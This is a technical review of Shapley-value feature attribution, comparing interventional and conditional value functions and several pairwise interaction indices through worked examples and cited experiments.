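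Janzing and colleagues considered the conditional average the wrong target, and they wrote their paper partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of it. They named a paper by Aas, Jullum and Løland as an example. Aas and her colleagues draw the removed features from a Gaussian, a Gaussian copula or an empirical conditional distribution, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They offered these methods as more accurate approximations to Shapley values.

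### Credit for features the model ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn the objection about unused features into an axiom called Dummy, which requires a feature's attribution to be zero if changing the feature never changes the output of $f$, even if the feature changes $v$. They trained a linear model on ten features of diabetes patients using Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. Seven features dropped out of the model, but the conditional average still gave them nonzero attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone doing a fairness analysis could wrongly conclude that the model was sensitive to a feature it did not use.

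In another of their examples, the model $100x_1+x_2$ depends only slightly on $x_2$, and the data contain $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally often. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 while $x_1=1$ raises the output from 100 to 101. But the conditional Shapley value of $x_2$ falls from about 16.1 to −7.9, because $x_1$ must be 1 when $x_2=0$ but is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when $x_2=1$. The conditional interaction rises from about −33.2 to 16.8, even though the model is additive.

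Sparse data can make this much worse. Suppose each feature value of $x$ occurs in only one row. Keeping any one feature then singles out that row, so $v(S)=f(x)$ for every nonempty $S$. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that all features then get equal Shapley values, whatever the model. If $\Delta=f(x)-v(\emptyset)$, every main effect is $\Delta$ and every pairwise interaction is $-\Delta$. Ten features would have 45 identical pairwise interactions that provide no information about the model. This problem comes from estimating the conditional average by exact matching. Smoothing reduces it, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions then depended on the amount of smoothing.

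Their claim that conditional attributions are not linear in the model is weaker. They compare attributions for $y^2$, $x$ and $y^2+x$ at the input $x=5$, $y=5$. Feature $y$ gets 22.5 for the first model and 0 for the second, but 13.25 for their sum. They get 22.5 and 0 by treating each of the first two models as a function of a single feature. If both features are players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 and 2 for these models, which sum to 13.25. The conditional average is linear in the model as long as the set of features stays fixed.

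Defenders of the conditional average accept that it credits unused features. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues describe a debate over "indirect influence", which concerns whether a feature should count as an input if changing it alone never changes the output, but it is a statistical proxy for a feature that does matter. They cite Adler and co-authors, whose information-based approach implies that it should, since this can reveal redlining, where a model uses a proxy for a characteristic such as race. They also cite Merrick and Taly, who consider it paradoxical to credit such a feature.

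Chen and colleagues demonstrate indirect influence with a linear model of five-year mortality, trained on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference in a US health survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but when they added it to the explanation, it received credit under the conditional average and the other features received less. They suggest that the same method could detect a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers had excluded, though they add that a simple correlation analysis could also find proxies for that feature.

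The credit doesn't have to reflect a causal effect in the world either. In an example from *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020), smoking can appear important to a lung-cancer model that doesn't use it, because genotype influences both smoking and cancer. The paper attributes the mismatch to the value function rather than the Shapley value.

### Whether "unused" is well defined

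*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) questions whether the distinction between used and unused features is meaningful. If the features obey an exact constraint, one can rewrite a model in many ways without changing its output on any real input. For example, if the other features determine a person's sex, one can replace sex in the model's formula with a function of those features. Sex is then an unused input, but every prediction on real inputs stays the same.

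An engineered feature has the same effect on interactions. Kumar and colleagues describe data with two standard normal features and a third feature $x_3=x_1x_2$. Compare the models $f=x_3$ and $g=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ independent. The two models agree on all possible data, but their nonzero coefficients are:

| Model | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $f=x_3$ | $m(3)=1$ | $m(3)=1,\ m(12)=1,\ m(123)=-1$ |
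| $g=x_1x_2$ | $m(12)=1$ | $m(3)=1,\ m(12)=1,\ m(123)=-1$ |

The interventional average produces a main effect for one model and a pairwise interaction for the other. The conditional average produces the same terms for both models, including a three-way term that removes the double counting. Which average is preferable depends on whether one wants to compare the programs or the information they use.

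Frye and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They fine-tuned a second version with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional Shapley value of sex, averaged over the data, was zero in the second version. The conditional values were similar for both. Frye and colleagues conclude that the interventional average can hide bias. Their experiment also shows a limit of the conditional average, which would barely change if a developer stopped the model from responding to sex directly.

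### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to the interventional average is that it evaluates the model on off-distribution inputs. It keeps some feature values from one row and takes the rest from another, which can produce an image of a digit with patches from other digits or, in an example from *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024), a driver's licence for someone under 16. Frye and colleagues consider this a case of garbage in, garbage out, because the training data place little or no constraint on the model's output for such inputs.

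Interactions are especially exposed to extrapolation because they use more averages over artificial combinations. A main effect, $v(i)-v(\emptyset)$, uses one. A pairwise coefficient uses three if the model has more than two features, and a three-way coefficient uses seven if it has more than three. An interaction coefficient is a difference between such averages, so it can come entirely from differences in how the model extrapolates.

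Consider two bits that are always equal, and a model that returns 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$. No data determine its outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If these are $a$ and $b$, the interventional interaction at $(1,1)$ is $\tfrac12-\tfrac12(a+b)$, while the conditional interaction is always $-\tfrac12$:

| Model | $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | Interventional interaction | Conditional interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
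| AND | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Extreme extrapolation | −10 | −10 | 10.5 | −0.5 |

All four models fit the data perfectly. The interventional interaction varies without limit across them because of outputs that never appear while the bits match. However, the models are different programs, and the conditional average can't detect the differences, which would matter if the bits stopped matching after deployment.

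Frye and colleagues also compared the averages on synthetic data in which they knew why some points were unusual. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. They trained an isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, which reached 100% accuracy. They counted an explanation as correct only if the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. Interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong much less often.

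This task depends almost entirely on interactions. Each feature alone has the same distribution in normal points and outliers, so the conditional main effects of an ideal detector are all zero. With little noise, any one of the first five features together with any one of the other 15 is enough to identify an outlier. Knowing both values raises the probability that the point is an outlier from 0.01 to almost 1, so the conditional interaction of each such pair is about 0.99.

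The interventional average mixes the outlier's values with values from mostly normal points, and the forest classified many of these mixtures as outliers. Frye and colleagues attribute this to uncontrolled model behaviour outside the data. But an input whose readings contradict one another is abnormal, so the forest may have been correct. A classifier using the true probabilities of the two classes would treat an input with a single deviating reading as normal, because one misread feature is far more likely than the four or more needed to make it an outlier. Two detectors could therefore be equally accurate on the data and still have different interventional interactions.

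Rozenfeld replies that these problems are practical ones, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation, and that practitioners can often remedy them at least partly. He leaves the remedies to a later paper. His reply is most convincing when the unusual combinations are rare, because more data could then determine the model's behaviour there, but more data would not help if the combinations are impossible.

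### Faults on both sides

Kumar and colleagues conclude that choosing either average creates problems. The interventional average depends on how the model extrapolates. The conditional average requires up to $2^d$ different distributions, and its results depend on which features one chooses to include.

They show this dependence by adding an exact copy, $C$, of a feature $B$ to a model that also has a feature $A$. Every prediction on real data remains the same, but the conditional Shapley values of both $A$ and $B$ can change. The reason is clearer in Möbius coefficients. The copy introduces a new interaction $m(BC)=-m(B)$, which removes the duplicated main effect, and a three-way term $m(ABC)=-m(AB)$, which removes the duplicated interaction. As a result, the Shapley value of $A$ goes from

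$$m(A)+\tfrac12m(AB)\quad\text{to}\quad m(A)+\tfrac23m(AB).$$

The copy therefore changes the Shapley value of $A$ only if $A$ and $B$ interact. The total for $B$ and its copy is $m(B)+\tfrac13m(AB)$, compared with $m(B)+\tfrac12m(AB)$ for $B$ alone. If $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits could produce different numbers because only one included $C$. The interventional average would give no credit to a copy that the model ignored, but a model trained with the copy could rely on $B$ and $C$ in any proportion.

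### Choosing by purpose

As a compromise, Chen and colleagues propose using the interventional average to be "true to the model" and the conditional average to be "true to the data". They support each choice with an experiment.

The first experiment used a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers on a peer-to-peer lending site would default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their means, one at a time in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking than under the conditional one. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the interventional Shapley value in a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, exactly the change from setting feature $i$ to its mean.

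In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real expression data for 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of the genes. They explained a Lasso model of the response, and the conditional average recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, while the conditional average spreads credit across the group. They also found that replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, which spreads the coefficients themselves, let the interventional average do much the same. Both experiments used models that are linear, at least in the log odds. Such models have no interventional interactions, so the experiments don't test whether the compromise works for pairwise terms.

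Suppose an auditor wants to know how a lending model uses sex, a protected attribute. The interventional average is appropriate for testing whether entering a different sex would change the score. With this average, a pairwise term between sex and income means that the model treats income differently for men and women. The auditor needs the conditional average to test whether the scores reflect sex through other features. But if the model uses only occupation, which is correlated with sex, the conditional average produces an interaction between sex and occupation that only corrects for their overlap, as with the two-bit model $x_1$.

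Developers can also manipulate audits. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP software generates, which made the explanations look fair. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer therefore can't rely on the interventional average alone, even for the first question.

The compromise works better for a researcher who wants to know what predicts an outcome. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the true probability $p(y\mid x)$, its conditional value function approaches $p(y\mid x_S)$. The pairwise term for two features becomes

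$$m(12)=p(y\mid x_1,x_2)-p(y\mid x_1)-p(y\mid x_2)+p(y).$$

An interaction computed with conditional averages compares what the features predict together with what they predict separately, and it is the same for every optimal model. It still combines the effects of synergy and redundancy, which need separate measures.

Frye and colleagues checked the corresponding claim for Shapley values on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then trained 1,024 new forests, one for each subset of the ten features. Shapley values calculated from the accuracy of these forests agreed with the original forest's conditional values. On abalone data with seven closely correlated measurements, the interventional average sometimes gave a feature a negative share of the model's accuracy.

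In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) partly disagree with Chen and colleagues' labels. They regard conditional values as true to both the model and the data, because the conditional average still depends on the fitted model, which can contain prior assumptions and miss patterns in the data. For a poor model, the pairwise term above describes the model's errors as well as the outcome.

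### Causal relationships among the features

Rozenfeld rejects the compromise and argues that the conditional average is causally unsound. When there are two features and $X_1$ causes $X_2$, an attribution that follows the causal order gives $m(1)$ to $X_1$ and $m(2)+m(12)$ to $X_2$. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, the interaction $m(12)$ goes to $X_1$ instead. The conditional Shapley value averages these two attributions. Rozenfeld concludes that it treats correlation as causation in both directions at once.

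The calculation is correct, but it doesn't establish this conclusion. A Shapley value for two players is always the average over the two orders, so the interventional Shapley value has the same form. The criticism applies if a reader treats the conditional average as the result of an intervention, and so takes a conditional interaction as an effect of changing the features. It doesn't apply to a reader who only wants to know how the expected prediction changes with more information.

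*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) also uses interventions, but on the features in the world rather than on the inputs to the program. The average therefore depends on the causal relationships among the features. If two features are correlated only because of a common cause, setting one doesn't change the other, and the result is the interventional Shapley value. If each causes the other, the result is the conditional Shapley value. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, setting $X_1$ changes $X_2$ but not the reverse. In that case, the AND gate at $r=0.8$ has $v(1)=0.9$, $v(2)=0.5$ and an interaction of 0.05, halfway between the interventional 0.45 and the conditional −0.35.

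Such methods need causal knowledge that is often unavailable. Kumar and colleagues see a related method's sensitivity to this knowledge as a significant limitation. Rozenfeld replies that leaving the causal structure unspecified doesn't avoid the issue, because each average then rests on its own implicit assumptions about that structure.

### Splitting the conditional value

Michiels and colleagues prefer to report both kinds of influence. In their example, a model returns $x_1$ and ignores a correlated feature $x_2$. In court, $x_1$ might be a previous offence and $x_2$ race, and a defendant should see that race plays no direct part. In a hospital, $x_1$ might be a high heart rate and $x_2$ obesity, and a patient may want to know that losing weight could lower the predicted risk. The hospital example assumes that obesity affects heart rate, which correlation alone can't show. Michiels and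 colleagues agree that causal relationships would be more intuitive, but they use the conditional average because the causal structure is often unknown.

Their method splits the conditional gain from adding feature $i$ to a set $S$ into two parts. The interventional part sets $x_i$ but draws the remaining features given only $x_S$. The dependence part is the further change when the remaining features are drawn given $x_i$ as well:

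$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_S]}_{\text{interventional part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S,x_i]-\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S]}_{\text{dependence part}},$$

where $R$ contains the features that are still missing. Averaging over all orders splits each conditional Shapley value into the same two parts.

For the model $x_1$ with two bits at $r=0.8$, the conditional Shapley values at $(1,1)$ are 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$. The method correctly assigns all of the 0.2 to dependence. It assigns all of the 0.3 to intervention, but the ordinary interventional Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.5. The two differ because when $x_2$ comes first, conditioning on it already accounts for most of the value of $x_1$. The interventional part therefore cannot replace the interventional Shapley value, and Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the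 parts are not themselves Shapley values.

The split is clear for single features but ambiguous for interactions between pairs. The conditional interaction in this example is −0.4. If we calculate it as the change in the gain from $x_1$ when $x_2$ is already present, the split assigns all of it to intervention. If we swap the two features in that calculation, the split assigns all of it to dependence.

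### Positions in 2026

Recent work has not settled the dispute. The subtitle of *cc-Shapley* (2026), *Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context*, is close to the view of Heskes and colleagues. In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey recommend choosing the average to fit the question, with the interventional average for debugging and the conditional average for predictive importance. They also ask researchers to report which one they used.

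Papers still differ on who holds which position. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Aas, Frye and their co-authors as supporters of the interventional approach and Sundararajan and Najmi as supporters of the observational one, which reverses the two sides. Sarpong and Commey write that Frye and colleagues compute "the interventional quantity" over realistic combinations only. But the formula in Frye and colleagues' paper is the ordinary conditional average, and Sarpong and Commey cite that paper earlier in their survey when they define the conditional value.

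For the AND gate at $r=0.8$, all four inputs occur in the data, so restricting the interventional average to realistic combinations would leave the interaction at 0.45. The formula that Frye and colleagues use gives −0.35 instead.

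## How Shapley-style indices fold higher-order terms into lower ones

A model with 20 features has over a million Möbius coefficients, far too many to report. Most explanations therefore stop at order 1, with 20 Shapley values, or at order 2, which adds 190 pairs. To make the explanation add up to the prediction, each method folds the higher-order terms into the ones it reports, but methods use different rules for this. A reported pairwise interaction thus depends on the folding rule as well as on whether the average is interventional or conditional.

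### Four folding rules

The oldest of these methods is the Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens put on an axiomatic footing in 1999. For a pair of features, it starts from the discrete derivative

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T),$$

which is the interaction of $i$ and $j$ when the features in $T$ are already present. With $T$ empty, it equals $m(ij)$. The index averages this derivative over all sets $T$ that lack both features, and gives each size of $T$ the same total weight. In Möbius coefficients, the index for any set $S$ is

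$$I(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

For a single feature, the index is the Shapley value. A pair receives its own coefficient, half of each three-way coefficient that includes it, a third of each four-way coefficient, and so on. If we report single features and pairs together, the index counts each three-way coefficient two and a half times, because each of its three features receives a third of it and each of its three pairs receives half.

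The other three indices avoid this overcounting. Their terms add up to $f(x)-v(\emptyset)$, a property called efficiency. If $n$ is the cut-off, meaning the highest order reported, all three have the form

$$I_n(S)=m(S)+\sum_{T\supset S,\;|T|>n}w\,m(T),$$

where the share $w$ depends only on $n$ and the sizes of $S$ and $T$.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) divides each coefficient above the cut-off equally among its subsets of size $n$. Smaller subsets receive nothing, so every term below the cut-off equals its Möbius coefficient. At the cut-off, the index is again an average of discrete derivatives, but with more weight on small sets $T$. With three features, the derivative for a pair has weight $\tfrac23$ when the third feature is absent and $\tfrac13$ when it is present, while the Shapley interaction index uses $\tfrac12$ for each.

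Bordt and von Luxburg define $n$-Shapley values by keeping the Shapley interaction index at order $n$ and correcting the lower orders. For $n=2$, they subtract half of each pair's index from the Shapley value of each member:

$$I_2(i)=\phi_i-\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}I(ij).$$

For larger $n$, the corrections use the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins $1,-\tfrac12,\tfrac16$ and makes the total come out right.

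Faith-Shap starts from a regression. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, look for the terms up to order $n$ whose sums come closest to the whole game:

$$\min_{I}\sum_{T\subseteq D}\mu(T)\Big(v(T)-\sum_{S\subseteq T,\;|S|\le n}I(S)\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(T)\propto\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|T|}\,|T|\,(d-|T|)}.$$

SHAP software uses the same coalition weights to estimate Shapley values by regression, and for $n=1$ the solution is the Shapley value. The weight formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, so the fit has to be exact for both. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a closed form by Tsai and colleagues to calculate the index for 20 features in under ten seconds. The algorithm takes the million values of $v(S)$ as input, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed to estimate them.

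The table shows how much of a coefficient of order $t$ goes to each feature and each pair in it when the cut-off is 2. The formulas come from the appendix of *InstaSHAP*.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Feature, pair at $t=3$ | Feature, pair at $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | $\frac1t$ | $\frac1{t-1}$ | $\frac13,\ \frac12$ | $\frac14,\ \frac13$ |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | $\frac{2}{t(t-1)}$ | $0,\ \frac13$ | $0,\ \frac16$ |
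| 2-Shapley | $-\frac{t-2}{2t}$ | $\frac1{t-1}$ | $-\frac16,\ \frac12$ | $-\frac14,\ \frac13$ |
| Faith-Shap | $-\frac{2(t-2)}{t(t+1)}$ | $\frac{6}{t(t+1)}$ | $-\frac16,\ \frac12$ | $-\frac15,\ \frac3{10}$ |

A game with three features that is worth 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise shows why Faith-Shap produces negative shares. The game's only nonzero coefficient is $m(123)=1$. If each feature gets $a$ and each pair gets $b$, fitting the full set exactly requires $3a+3b=1$. The approximation is then $a$ when one feature is present and $2a+b$ when two are, although the true value is 0 in both cases. Shapley-Taylor uses $a=0$ and $b=\tfrac13$, which gives errors of 0 and $\tfrac13$. Faith-Shap uses $a=-\tfrac16$ and $b=\tfrac12$, which gives errors of $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac16$ and halves the total squared error.

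2-Shapley values and Faith-Shap treat three-way coefficients the same way but differ at higher orders. A ten-way coefficient of 1 adds a total of −4 to the main effects and 5 to the pairwise terms under 2-Shapley values, about −1.45 and 2.45 under Faith-Shap, and 0 and 1 under Shapley-Taylor.

### The axioms behind the choice

All four indices are linear in $v$, treat interchangeable features alike, and give nothing to a feature that never changes $v$. For $n=1$, adding efficiency to these three axioms leaves only the Shapley value. For larger $n$, many indices remain possible, so each proposal needs a further condition.

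The Shapley interaction index satisfies a recursive axiom instead of efficiency. Under this axiom, the interaction of $i$ and $j$ must equal the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present minus the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always absent. Shapley-Taylor keeps efficiency and adds the interaction distribution axiom, under which a pure interaction among the features in $T$ contributes nothing to any smaller set below the cut-off. Faith-Shap also keeps efficiency, but its terms must solve a weighted regression of the kind above. Bordt and von Luxburg derive $n$-Shapley values from their recursive construction rather than from an extra axiom.

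Tsai and colleagues consider the recursive and interaction distribution axioms less natural than the original Shapley axioms, and they argue that Shapley-Taylor gives too much weight to the highest reported order. Shapley-Taylor's advantage is that its main effects don't change when the cut-off rises from 2 to 3. Faith-Shap's main effects can change because they are regression coefficients, and adding terms to a regression usually changes the existing coefficients.

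### Folding with independent features

Consider the model

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3,$$

with independent features that each have a mean of zero. The interventional and conditional averages then agree, and each term in the formula is one Möbius coefficient. Feature 1 receives all of $x_1$, half of $x_1x_2$ and a third of $x_1x_2x_3$:

$$\phi_1=x_1+\tfrac12x_1x_2+\tfrac13x_1x_2x_3.$$

At the input $(1,1,1)$ all five terms equal 1, and the prediction is 5. The explanations are:

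| Explanation | $x_1$, $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $\{1,2\}$ | $\{1,3\}$, $\{2,3\}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1.83 | 1.33 | – | – | 5 |
| Shapley interaction, with Shapley values | 1.83 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor, $n=2$ | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 2-Shapley and Faith-Shap | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The formula contains no separate $x_1x_3$ term, but every order-2 explanation includes a positive interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$. This interaction comes entirely from the three-way product. No correlation is involved, so changing the average would not remove it.

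For any of the three efficient explanations, splitting each pair's value equally between its members and adding the halves to their individual values recovers the Shapley values. For $x_1$, Shapley-Taylor gives $1+\tfrac12(1.33+0.33)=1.83$. This always works because each index treats the members of a higher-order term alike, so each member ends up with an equal share of that term after the split. The three indices can therefore assign different values to pairs and still yield the same Shapley values.

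Dhamdhere and colleagues use a similar model, $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$ with binary inputs, to argue for Shapley-Taylor. At $(1,1,1)$, with missing features set to zero, Shapley-Taylor gives main effects of 1, as expected, and pairwise interactions of $c/3$. They compare this with the Shapley interaction index, which gives $c/2$ for each pair, and define its main effects by the 2-Shapley formula. They report main effects of $1-c/3$, which would be negative for $c>3$, but their formula gives $1-c/6$, which is negative only for $c>6$. A large positive three-way interaction can still give a feature a negative main effect, even though the feature raises the output in every context. This objection applies equally to Faith-Shap.

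The contrast is even sharper for a majority vote among three bits. With the same baseline and input, $v$ is 1 if at least two features are kept and 0 otherwise.

| Explanation | Each feature | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, $n=2$ | 0 | $\frac13$ | – |
| 2-Shapley and Faith-Shap | $\frac13$ | 0 | – |

Shapley-Taylor describes the vote as all interaction, and the other two describe it as purely additive. The Shapley interaction index for all three features is −2, which is their Möbius coefficient: the three pairs already contribute 3, and the output is only 1. The index is zero for every pair because half of the −2 cancels the pair's coefficient of 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues nevertheless find the zeros unexpected and call the −2 unintuitive. A reader could not reconstruct the vote from either description, because the additive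 one has errors of $\tfrac13$ for sets of one or two features, and Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features but has an error of $\tfrac23$ for pairs.

Dhamdhere and colleagues calculated order-2 Shapley-Taylor values for a neural network that scored the sentiment of film reviews. In a sentence saying that fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", they found an interaction between two words equal to 0.778 of the total change in score, and interpreted it as negation. That interpretation is plausible, but a value at the cut-off also includes shares of all larger groups that contain the pair, so the number alone does not show how much of the effect needs only those two words.

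### Folding when features are correlated

For two bits, an order-2 explanation has nothing to fold, and the three efficient indices return the Möbius coefficients. At order 1, each bit receives its main effect plus half the interaction. At $(1,1)$ with $r=0.8$, the results are:

| Model | Average | $m(1)$ | $m(2)$ | $m(12)$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Interventional | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
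| $x_1$ | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| AND | Interventional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| AND | Conditional | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| XOR | Interventional | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| XOR | Conditional | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the model is $x_1$, the interventional and conditional averages still disagree after folding. Folding splits the conditional interaction of −0.4 equally between the two bits, which lowers each bit's attribution by 0.2. The unused bit has a conditional main effect of 0.4, so its Shapley value is 0.2 rather than zero.

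For AND, the two averages give the same Shapley values, although they give interactions of opposite sign. The bits are interchangeable at this input, so they receive equal shares, and under both averages the shares add up to $1-0.45=0.55$. Each bit therefore gets 0.275, regardless of the interaction. For general $r$, both averages give each bit $(3-r)/8$.

At $(1,0)$, where the bits differ, the interventional Shapley values are 0.025 and −0.475, but the conditional ones are 0.225 and −0.675. At $(0,0)$ even the Möbius coefficients agree. The Shapley values under the two averages are thus identical for 90% of the rows in this dataset. For XOR they agree at all four inputs, because swapping the bits never changes the output. Similar Shapley values under both averages are therefore weak evidence that the choice of average doesn't matter for interactions.

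Folding can also reorder the pairs under a single average. In the earlier four-feature function of Fumagalli and colleagues, the three-way interventional coefficient at $\rho=0.9$ is 3.7. An order-2 explanation adds a share of it to both $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$:

| Pair | Möbius coefficient | Shapley-Taylor | 2-Shapley and Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1,2\}$ | 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| $\{1,3\}$ | −1.8 | −0.57 | 0.05 |

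Among the pairs, $\{1,3\}$ has by far the largest Möbius coefficient in absolute value, but by far the smallest interaction value in both folded versions. Two studies that both report "interventional pairwise interactions" could therefore rank the same pairs in opposite orders.

### When there is nothing to fold

The three efficient indices agree if all Möbius coefficients above the cut-off order are zero. Each term then equals $m(S)$, and the explanation reproduces the game exactly. Kim and Lee state this property for Faith-Shap, and it holds for any value function. Whether a model meets the condition depends on which average, interventional or conditional, defines the value function.

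Bordt and von Luxburg's recovery theorem says when it does. Suppose $f$ is an additive model with interactions up to order $n$, meaning a sum of functions that each use at most $n$ features. Then $n$-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap at order $n$ all equal the Möbius coefficients, provided that either

- $v$ is the interventional average, with any dependence among the features; or
- $v$ is the conditional average and the features are independent.

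As the earlier discussion of additive models showed, neither case produces a coefficient of order higher than $n$.

If the model has interactions, the theorem guarantees only that the explanation is one valid way of writing $f$ as a sum. That sum need not match the formula in the code, as the constant main effects of XOR showed. Bordt and von Luxburg also prove a converse: whenever $f$ is written as a sum of terms, one for each set of features, those terms are the Möbius coefficients of some value function, so choosing an average means choosing a decomposition.

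To show that the conditional average really needs independence, they use the Gaussian example given earlier, $f=x_1+x_2$ with correlation $\rho$. After folding, the conditional Shapley value of the first feature is

$$\phi_1=\left(1+\tfrac\rho2\right)x_1-\tfrac\rho2x_2.$$

The interventional value is $x_1$. With $\rho=0.8$ and $x_1=1$, the conditional value is 1.8 when $x_2=-1$, 1.4 when $x_2=0$ and 1 when $x_2=1$. A plot of the conditional $\phi_1$ against $x_1$ would show a cloud of points, which readers often interpret as a sign of interactions, although this model has none.

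With more features, conditional terms can have orders above any cut-off below $d$, so the choice of index can change the attributions even for a model that uses only one feature. For example, if three bits are always equal and the model returns $x_1$, the conditional coefficients at $(1,1,1)$ are 0.5 for each bit, −0.5 for each pair and 0.5 for all three. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives each pair −0.33, while 2-Shapley and Faith-Shap give −0.25. Under the interventional average, all three indices give 0.5 to $x_1$ and zero to everything else.

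The amount of folding in practice depends on the model. Unlike Gevaert and Saeys, Bordt and von Luxburg found models with many high-order interactions. They calculated the average order of the interventional terms, weighted by absolute size, for four types of classifier on four datasets. Nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high average orders but tended to be less accurate than additive models without interactions. A random forest that predicted income also relied on very high-order terms. Order-1 and order-2 explanations of such models include folded higher-order terms, even when they use the interventional average.

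### What an additive model can reveal

*InstaSHAP* proves in Theorem 1 that conditional Shapley values can distinguish any two models in a class if no model in the class has conditional interactions. The values at one input and at all inputs that differ from it in one feature are enough. Without conditional interactions, each Shapley value is the feature's own main effect, and adding the main effects reconstructs the model up to a constant. Once the class includes interactions, two different models can produce the same values at all of these inputs. This second part of the proof assumes that the class is at least as rich as the set of all models without conditional interactions. In a small class, Shapley values may still distinguish the models, as they do for $x_1$ and AND in the table above. Theorem 2 extends the result to Faith-Shap at order $n$ and conditional interactions above that order.

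Theorem 3 is the earlier result that models without conditional interactions are a strict subset of additive models when features are correlated. Theorem 4 extends it to any order $n<d$: models whose conditional terms all have order $n$ or lower are a strict subset of additive models with interactions up to order $n$. They are a subset because a model is the sum of its conditional terms.

Based on these results, *InstaSHAP* suggests checking SHAP explanations by training an additive model without interactions on the same data as the black box. If this model matches the black box's accuracy or predictions, users can generally trust the SHAP explanations for that dataset. Otherwise, either someone needs to train a better additive model or Shapley values are too simple for the task.

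If even the best additive model can't match the black box, the check fails and the black box must contain interactions. By Theorem 3 it also has conditional interactions, which Shapley values fold into single numbers. A model can pass the check and still have conditional interactions. For example, the model $x_1$ with two correlated bits passes perfectly, but its conditional Shapley values fold in an interaction of −0.4 and credit an unused feature. A pass also doesn't guarantee anything about interventional values, because models that agree on all the data can have different interventional interactions, as AND and $x_1$ do when the bits always match. The check would be sound for the interventional average if the additive model also matched the black box on the artificial inputs.

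In the experiments, the simple additive model fell short every time:

| Task | Measure | Black box | Additive, no interactions | Additive, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals | Error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species in a forest | Accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs | Accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird families in photographs | Accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

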